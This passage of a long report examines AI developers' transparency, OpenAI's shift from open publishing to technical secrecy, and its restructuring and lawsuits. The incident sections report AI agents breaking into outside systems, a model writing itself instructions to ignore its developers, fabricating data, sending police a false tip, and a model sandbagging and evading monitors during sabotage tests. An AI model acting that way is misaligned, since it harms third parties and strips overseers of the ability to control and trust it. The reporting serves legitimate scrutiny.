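The Foundation Model Transparency Index has found that most developers disclose little about their training data or energy use, which suggests that safety accounts for only part of their secrecy. But this finding can't show what else motivates them. A developer may not publish energy figures because they would help rivals or embarrass it, or because it never compiled them. Nor does secrecy about wages prove that safety is a pretext elsewhere, since a developer that hides its wages out of embarrassment could still withhold model weights out of a sincere fear of misuse.

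A safety claim is more believable when acting on it costs the developer money. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that it would at first let only trusted testers use the most powerful of these abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricting a product reduces sales, unlike keeping a training method secret, which protects them. The restriction is still imperfect evidence of concern about safety, because a warning that a model is too powerful for general release is also good publicity.

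Training methods are the hardest case because developers have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold them. The usual argument about misuse is fairly weak, since a criminal who cannot afford the computing power could do little with the published method for training a leading model. The argument is stronger for a hostile government with its own data centres, and for cheap techniques that add a dangerous ability to an existing model. But such a government can use much the same information as a commercial rival, so a developer that hides its methods from one also hides them from the other.

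Whom a developer tells in confidence can suggest whether it is withholding information because of misuse or competition. If it worries mainly about misuse, it should be willing to show its methods to government officials and to evaluators who can keep them secure. If it worries about rivals, it will hesitate to show them to anyone who also works for a rival. Anthropic gave this reason for not routinely sharing its models' architecture with outside evaluators. Developers can also state a reason for each item they withhold, as Anthropic did when it labelled most of the redactions METR examined as protecting intellectual property.

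The argument about a race is even harder to separate from commercial interest, because a developer protecting its lead for safety will behave much like one protecting its profits. The lead makes the public safer only if the developer would give up some of it to fix a dangerous model.

### The growth of safety disclosure

Besides system cards, developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework explains in advance which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report, the newest of the three, brings the evidence together and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous a model is.

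System cards now cover more kinds of risk. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of misalignment, meaning model behavior that developers or users did not intend. The same month, OpenAI began publishing some of its safety test results on a web page, such as how often its models make things up. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the page as a response to claims that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously. OpenAI said it would keep updating the page, unlike system cards, which report results at a model's launch.

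In October, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic included a review by METR and redacted some of the text. It had concluded that Opus 4 was not capable enough for its policy to require such a report, but wrote one as practice for later models. In February 2026 it published another, on Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for future frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the report's finding that in some tests the model had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts to develop chemical weapons. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible".

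Developers have also begun to publish facts about their own use of AI. According to Scripps News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February. By "led" it meant that Claude could take a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviewed the work. Anthropic also said that it ran about 30,000 AI agents internally at any given time and used 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring. The public can see from these figures how quickly AI is taking over AI research, but the figures would not help a rival train a model.

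Safety disclosure has grown at the leading developers, and at OpenAI it grew while technical disclosure shrank. OpenAI predicted this combination in its 2018 Charter, which supports the safety explanation. But commercial motives would produce the same pattern, because published safety tests reassure customers and regulators and rarely reveal much that a rival can copy. The pattern is evidence against the claim that developers disclose less of everything as they become more commercial.

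A longer document may still leave out what readers most need to know. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its tests of biological risk but could not tell from them whether the model o1-preview met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. AI companies also "do the homework and grade the homework", as the policy researcher Peter Wildeford put it, because they choose the tests and judge the results.

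The growth is also uneven across the industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations were adopting responsible AI policies and that researchers had created more safety benchmarks, but that this progress was not keeping pace with deployment.

### Late and missing system cards

In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public models. As Transformer notes, some people argue that the promise did not require Google to publish the report when it released the model. Either way, people used the model for weeks without knowing whether Google had tested it for dangerous abilities.

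OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. It said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one that advanced the limits of what AI could do. A new model that is no more capable than an older one may add little risk. But the developer makes that judgement itself, and outsiders have trouble checking it without the information a system card would contain.

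Google had always been for-profit and OpenAI was still under its nonprofit's control, so corporate form does not explain both lapses well. Competition to release models first may be a better explanation, though neither company gave that reason. Publishing a system card late keeps its contents secret only briefly and mainly saves time before a launch. This suggests that competition can reduce safety disclosure even when the information would give rivals almost no advantage.

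### The Future of Life Institute's findings on safety commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. Five of the companies also answered an optional survey. The table shows the overall grades and those for information sharing, which covers policy positions and voluntary commitments as well as published information.

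| Developer | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

OpenAI, the only one of the nine that began as a nonprofit, ranks second, with for-profit developers both above and below it. DeepSeek and Mistral are known for releasing open weights but have the lowest grades for information sharing, and neither has published a safety framework. A developer can therefore release its model weights and still disclose little about the models' risks.

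The institute's most serious finding about the leaders was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its promise with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's revised framework also lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

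These changes weaken the argument that developers should keep methods secret to avoid a race. If a developer will pause only when its rivals do, it may use the time it gains through secrecy to build a stronger model instead of making the current one safer. The changes also make published frameworks less informative, because readers learn what a developer intends today but not whether it will keep to that plan under pressure. But the developers made the changes in public, so outsiders could compare the old and new promises.

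The grades warrant some caution. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor safety practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models allow outside scrutiny, without which a few companies decide privately what is safe for everyone. Mistral's complaint is a reasonable criticism of its overall grade, but it does not explain why a developer of open models could not also publish a safety framework.

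### Incident reports in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching records of its own tests, and it urged other developers to do the same. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found further cases in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. Later that month, OpenAI published a full technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which it had investigated with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike.

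OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stayed quiet for weeks after its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It admitted some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

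On 16 September, OpenAI published reports on six more incidents, along with a procedure for disclosing future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found these instructions in 27 summaries of the model's own work. Another model searched public code for exposed access keys and, when it still could not find the earnings data a user wanted, made the data up. In a third case, agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to a public website so that other agents could retrieve it.

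OpenAI took between five and 16 weeks to disclose some of these incidents, based on the discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August given in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited until it had several incidents to report together.

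Under the new procedure, OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure and appeal to senior leaders if the safety and alignment teams reject it. But complex cases that involve third parties will take longer, and CNA reports that the Hugging Face incident would have fallen into this category. The short deadlines may therefore not apply to the incidents that matter most to people outside OpenAI.

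Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October that Claude had submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and used access tokens to reach public data that normally requires payment. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. It informed the government agencies involved but did not name most of the affected organisations, which had asked for confidentiality to protect their systems.

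On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the department on 8 October, after completing a technical review, according to the Japanese report @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of the 82 days, so most of the delay was a failure of monitoring rather than a decision to withhold information, although outsiders could not have told the difference at the time.

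### Whom the incident reports serve

A developer can benefit from reporting its models' misbehaviour because frightening stories make a model sound powerful. Both companies were preparing to sell shares when they published many of these reports, and Financial Express linked OpenAI's September disclosures to its delayed listing. Fried and Sabin reported that many security experts said basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents. A developer that presents a careless mistake as a sign of its model's growing abilities looks better than it should. OpenAI's alignment research lead, Kai Chen, accepted part of this criticism and blamed both weak controls and unexpectedly rapid progress.

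Developers may also hope to influence regulation. Chen said OpenAI hoped its disclosures would inform "shared standards and regulations". *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which cases OpenAI will report and what each report will contain. A regulator that needs rules quickly might borrow from it, and OpenAI could then get definitions and deadlines that already suit it. But the industry has no common standard for these reports, and somebody has to propose one. OpenAI said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

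The marketing explanation fits some of the evidence badly. A business that wants to use AI agents will not be reassured by a model that invents earnings data or sends the police a false tip. Reports can also create legal trouble. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko said in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that a victim's complaint could lead to a criminal investigation, and that companies using such incidents for marketing or fundraising were "playing with fire". OpenAI would have had little reason to keep the German wiki incident quiet if it had thought these stories were good advertising.

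The reports have also been useful, whatever the developers' motives. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face probably encouraged Anthropic to publish three cases of its own. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a third party's computer in January, and agreed to let METR investigate all four independently. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened, so late reporting is not limited to developers that began as nonprofits.

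The reports are least informative about how common such behaviour is. OpenAI warned that its six cases were not a complete list and did not show how often the behaviour occurred. A reader cannot tell whether 27 altered summaries were a rare fault or a common one without knowing how many tests and tasks its models had run.

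## What OpenAI disclosed at each stage of its restructuring, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's technical disclosure fell most sharply in March 2023, with the report on GPT-4, four years after OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary. If legal form explained the company's secrecy, disclosure should have fallen soon after that form changed, in March 2019 or October 2025.

| Date | Structure and money | Disclosure |
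|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI begins as a nonprofit | It promises to encourage publishing |
| January 2016 | | A co-founder privately predicts less openness |
| Mid-2017 | The founders agree that they need a for-profit company | |
| April 2018 | | The Charter predicts less publishing |
| February 2019 | | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 model |
| March 2019 | It announces the capped-profit subsidiary | |
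| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | |
| November 2019 | | It releases the full GPT-2 model |
| May–June 2020 | It begins selling access to its models | It publishes a detailed paper on GPT-3 but keeps the weights |
| November 2022 | It launches ChatGPT | It publishes no paper on the model |
| March 2023 | | It withholds nearly all technical details of GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | | It hides the reasoning of its o1 model from users |
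| August 2025 | | It releases open weights for gpt-oss, then GPT-5 with few technical details |
| October 2025 | The subsidiary becomes a PBC | |
| June 2026 | It files confidentially for a share sale | |
| July–September 2026 | | It publishes training-data summaries under EU law |
| December 2026 | The share sale slips to 2027 | |

### How the structure changed

The founders considered combining charity and business from the beginning. In May 2015, Altman suggested to Elon Musk an AI project that would give its technology to the world through a nonprofit but offer its staff "startup-like compensation". When Altman sent a plan for the nonprofit that November, Musk replied that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this reply, along with many other emails, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

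The cost of computing soon led the founders to consider a for-profit structure. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the smallest cluster of machines needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later Sutskever estimated that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, a huge sum for a charity with 55 employees. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and then become a for-profit company that also made hardware. In September Musk registered a public benefit corporation as the proposed new structure. According to OpenAI, the talks failed because Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

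OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it was trying to win a lawsuit. But the emails date from 2017 and show that its leaders wanted private investment about 20 months before they announced the capped-profit subsidiary. A simple comparison of OpenAI before and after March 2019 is therefore misleading. OpenAI was legally a nonprofit when it wrote its Charter and withheld GPT-2, but its leaders already expected to need investors.

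Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The nonprofit's board still had full legal control, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors left. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the board's legal control did not ensure that it was told about even the company's most important product.

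OpenAI (2024) argued in December of that year that a new structure would make the nonprofit "sustainable", because a successful business would fund it. Under that plan the nonprofit would have owned shares in a public benefit corporation (PBC) but no longer controlled the business. Former employees and others objected, and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion on those terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion.

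### Plans for secrecy before the first investor

OpenAI's founders did not plan to publish everything. In June 2015, six months before the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that they would keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Under his November plan, the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule.

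The best-known evidence is an email Sutskever sent his colleagues on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's public launch. Demis Hassabis, who led the rival laboratory DeepMind, had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, citing *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever summarised the essay's argument that if AI abilities could suddenly take off, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

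Sutskever accepted much of this. In an exchange reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), he wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup."

Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term" because it would attract researchers. On this view, openness was partly a hiring tool that OpenAI could drop once it had another way to attract people. The capped-profit subsidiary later provided one by allowing OpenAI to offer staff equity.

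However, the email would justify less secrecy than OpenAI later practised. Sutskever was writing about dangerous science near the point where someone could build very powerful AI, and he did not mention protecting revenue. The email was also private, and Hassabis complained in the same exchange that OpenAI's founders were giving interviews praising open-sourcing. Recruits and donors were therefore hearing a simpler promise than the founders had made to each other.

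In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The Charter does not give competition as a reason to publish less. OpenAI did worry in it that a race late in the development of AGI might leave no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first.

### Six models compared

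The table below covers OpenAI's main language models, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. "Code" means the code used to train the model, unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Size | Architecture | Training data | Computing power | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | Described, not released | No | Only for running the model | Small version at once, full model after nine months |
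| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 175 billion | Yes | Sources and proportions, but not which books | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | No | Only that it is a transformer | One general sentence | No | No | No |
| o1 (September 2024) | No | No | General categories | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 117 billion | Yes | Subjects and rough scale | Yes | Only for running the model | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No | No | Types of source and broad size ranges | No | No | No |

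OpenAI moved from openness to secrecy unevenly. It disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-3 but not GPT-2, even though it had taken on investors between the two. It also stopped releasing the weights of its leading language models about three years before it stopped publishing their size.

### GPT-2, withheld and then released

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fluently for several paragraphs. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. Citing the Charter, it said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI announced its capped-profit subsidiary 25 days later.

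The order of these events doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since OpenAI must have been preparing the subsidiary while it decided what to do with GPT-2, but its later behaviour does not fit that motive well. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had Microsoft's first billion dollars and was legally free to withhold the model and sell it. OpenAI explained that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

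By then OpenAI also had less to protect. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that users had rated at least moderately well, and the GPT-2 paper described this dataset in enough detail for others to rebuild it. In August 2019 two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used the description to train their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing power. Their success weakened both possible reasons for secrecy, because a criminal or a competitor with that much money could now do the same.

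GPT-2 is the clearest case in which OpenAI withheld a model for a stated safety reason and then released it when the danger appeared smaller than OpenAI had feared. Some researchers thought the episode was a publicity exercise, and press coverage of an AI "too dangerous to release" did make OpenAI better known.

### Detailed papers from a company with investors

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, fourteen months after creating its for-profit subsidiary. It disclosed the number of layers and the network width for eight versions of the model. It also listed the sources of the training data and their shares of the mix, from a filtered copy of the web archive Common Crawl (60%) down to Wikipedia (3%). OpenAI estimated that training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Outsiders could use these figures to estimate what the model had cost to train and what a rival would need to build one.

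In the paper, OpenAI listed two large collections of books from the internet but did not identify them, so authors could not tell whether it had used their work. It also did not release the model's weights. Two weeks after publishing the paper, it began selling access to its models over the internet. OpenAI gave three reasons for doing this instead of open-sourcing them: selling access would pay for its research, few organisations could run such a large model anyway, and it could cut off customers who misused the model.

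OpenAI gave financial, practical and safety reasons for the choice, and it served all three purposes. Still, commercialisation explains the timing better than the change in legal form does. OpenAI publicly released the full GPT-2 a few months after creating its subsidiary, and withheld the weights of its leading language model only when it had a product to sell. Its exclusive licence to Microsoft that September gave it another reason to withhold them.

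OpenAI continued to publish technical papers after it became a capped-profit company with paying customers. In early 2022 it described in detail how it had used ratings from about 40 people to train models to follow instructions. It gave the sizes of all three models and the computing power needed for the extra training. That September it released Whisper, a speech recognition model, with its weights and the code for running it.

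### The GPT-4 report

In its nearly 100-page report on GPT-4, OpenAI said little about how it had built the model beyond that it was a transformer trained on public data, such as internet data, and data licensed from others. OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

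Even the GPT-4 report's section on scaling, or how a model improves with more computing power, left out how much computing power was used to train GPT-4. OpenAI showed that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of that amount. Its charts set GPT-4's computing power to 1, so readers could see the ratios but not the amounts. This let OpenAI demonstrate its method without revealing how much a rival would have to spend.

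The next day, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI was keeping the model's details secret mainly because of competition, though he expected safety to become the more important reason. Neither his 2016 email, which made the safety case for secrecy, nor the Charter had given competition as a reason. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so freely, repeating his 2016 argument that it makes no sense to open-source extremely powerful AI.

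OpenAI had a lot to protect by then. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, had gained an estimated 100 million users in two months, Microsoft had announced a further investment in January 2023, and Google was rushing to release a competing chatbot. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4. These events happened too close together to separate the effect of revenue on disclosure from that of competition.

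They also cannot explain everything, because the change had begun slightly earlier. OpenAI never published a paper on GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, and its blog post launching ChatGPT did not mention the model's size. OpenAI could not have known then how popular ChatGPT would become, but it had been selling access to its models for more than two years. Commercialisation therefore remains a better explanation than the sudden success of one product.

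By contrast, OpenAI published more about the risks of GPT-4 than it had about those of any earlier model. It asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, and published a system card of about 60 pages on what they and its own staff had found. OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but it gave no names or dates.

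### Hidden reasoning and open weights

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. When OpenAI released a preview of the model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to be able to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of deception. A rival could have used the full text to train its own model, a practice called distillation. OpenAI also warned some users who tried to make the model reveal its reasoning.

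The decision was commercially sensible but did not protect OpenAI's lead for long. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar in ability to OpenAI's, with open weights and a paper on how it was trained. Eleven days later Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority.

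OpenAI followed this with the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. It published the architecture in detail and disclosed that training the larger model had taken 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but it did not release the training data. It allowed anyone to use both models commercially and left their reasoning visible. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that even this version did not reach the "high" danger level in its safety framework.

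Two days later it released GPT-5, a much more capable model. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, and wrote in the system card only that it had trained the GPT-5 models on "diverse datasets", with a brief list of source types. The EU's duty to summarise training data had taken effect five days before, as Open Future noted. So in one week, under the same legal form and executives, OpenAI published most of the technical details of one model and almost none for GPT-5, the model it earned its money from.

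OpenAI released gpt-oss twelve weeks before it converted to a PBC. DeepSeek's success and Altman's reaction to it are enough to explain the release, though it can hardly have hurt OpenAI's case with the officials reviewing the restructuring. Open releases continued after the conversion, and in the same week OpenAI published open weights for two models that classify unsafe content. OpenAI seems to give away weights when it loses few sales by doing so and may win back developers who would otherwise use a rival's free model.

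### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is as long as a short book, but its section on data and training has only three paragraphs. One repeats that the model learned from "diverse datasets", another explains in general terms what reasoning models do, and the last is about comparing test scores. None gives the model's size, architecture or computing power.

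By contrast, OpenAI published some unfavorable safety findings. It reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. When testers asked it to, Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI also kept a public log of changes to the card. Six days after publication, it added limitations to the alignment section, and it later corrected the scores from a set of health tests.

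Technical secrecy still makes the safety findings harder to use. OpenAI credited Astra's better behaviour to several changes, including the mix of training data and how it graded the model during training, but it did not describe the mix. Researchers at other developers who wanted to make their models safer would learn that something in the data had helped, but not what it was.

This pattern continued with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has long sections of safety findings on biological risks, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. He credited OpenAI with stating plainly that resistance to misuse had worsened in some respects and that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the "high"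 level for self-improvement. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its protections against distillation, so it was still guarding its models' outputs from rivals.

The EU's AI Act eventually led OpenAI to disclose somewhat more about its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the company released the model and three days before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. OpenAI finished the summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before it released that model. Its help pages say that it publishes these documents "in accordance with our obligations" under the Act.

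OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), the highest range on the form. OpenAI also used more than a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. It made some of the data with its own earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with unnamed models, including ones from other companies. It also trained on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' privacy settings.

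OpenAI left several answers vague. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl. The form asks for the most relevant internet domains, but OpenAI listed only kinds of site, such as patent archives and government resources. Asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, it ticked "other" instead of yes or no, and described partnerships that "may include" access to private content.

The GPT-3 paper was more exact, giving the number of tokens from each of five sources and the weight of each source in training. The EU's middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could report the same range even if one had used ten thousand times as much text as the other. OpenAI thus disclosed more about its training data voluntarily in 2020 than it did under a legal duty in 2026, though the 2026 summary covers subjects the paper did not, such as user data and copyright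 opt-outs.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He said that the $38 million he gave OpenAI in its early years had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken that duty and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, both men removed from their posts and the conversion reversed, according to Bloomberg.

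His lawyer Steven Molo made openness part of the case, telling the jury that Microsoft's money had let the two men grow rich while they failed to open-source OpenAI's technology or put safety first, both of which its founding documents required. Molo also argued that the nonprofit controlled the company in name only, because it had hired its first employees just a month before the trial and mainly made grants instead of doing research.

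OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, answered that no document or witness showed any condition on Musk's gifts or any promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk had joined many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before he left the board. OpenAI also said he had sued too late and his real aim was to help xAI, the competitor he founded in 2023. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that he sued because he could not have sole control of the company.

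The written evidence supported Musk less on openness than on charity. In its original certificate of incorporation, from 2015, OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" let OpenAI's leaders decide when openness applied, and OpenAI dropped the sentence from a later version of the certificate. Musk's "Yup" in January 2016 also shows that he had accepted that OpenAI would be less open in the future. But he had agreed to secrecy for safety reasons in an organisation that nobody owned, which does not mean he agreed to secrecy to protect a company's market position.

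The trial revealed more about money than about openness. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, nearly 800 times what Musk had donated. The public learned this only because of the lawsuit. A stake that large is a strong reason to keep valuable methods from competitors, but it does not prove that money influenced any decision about what to publish. Sutskever and Musk had discussed reducing openness years before anyone at OpenAI owned a share of it.

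On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. Therefore, no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or whether it ever had a duty to the public to make its technology open.

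Musk's lawyer has said he will appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk met the deadline was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Even a successful appeal on the deadline would not settle what the founders promised.

### The postponed share sale

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. It warned that the offering might take a while because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", but did not say what those things were (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). The attractions of staying private may include avoiding the disclosure that a listing requires and freedom from investors who react to every quarter's results.

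Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not hurry its IPO (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December the company had moved the IPO to the first half of 2027. Weak demand had led it to abandon a more ambitious plan, and it was now trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

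The delay means the public still depends on leaks and on what OpenAI chooses to announce. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, cites unnamed people as saying that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast. OpenAI volunteered more flattering figures, saying that it had over $130 billion on its balance sheet and that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in $3 billion a year.

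### Which changes followed a legal step

OpenAI's changes of legal form clearly affected what it disclosed about its organisation. The nonprofit's tax returns contained less information after 2019, and an annual report has been required since 2025. A similar effect on technical disclosure is much harder to find. In the fourteen months after March 2019, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 and published its most detailed paper on a leading model. It released GPT-5 before the 2025 conversion and GPT-6 Astra after it, and was about equally secretive about how it had built each. The main difference was that OpenAI published a summary of Astra's training data, which it did because of the EU's AI Act.

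Commercial events match the technical record better. OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its leading language models when it began selling access to them, and stopped publishing their size and training methods once it had a growing business and strong competitors. Competition could also make it more open, as it did when OpenAI released gpt-oss after DeepSeek's free model. Before any of this, the founders expected to publish less one day, and OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-2, both for stated reasons of safety. By GPT-4, OpenAI was also citing competition, which Sutskever put first.

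The subsidiary still matters to this history because it made Microsoft's investment possible. Microsoft invested $13 billion, over 300 times the $38 million Musk donated. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might have fallen behind and stayed open as a result. That would have fit Sutskever's expectation in 2016 that OpenAI would be open while it was a long way from success.

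## What the transparency indexes show about corporate form

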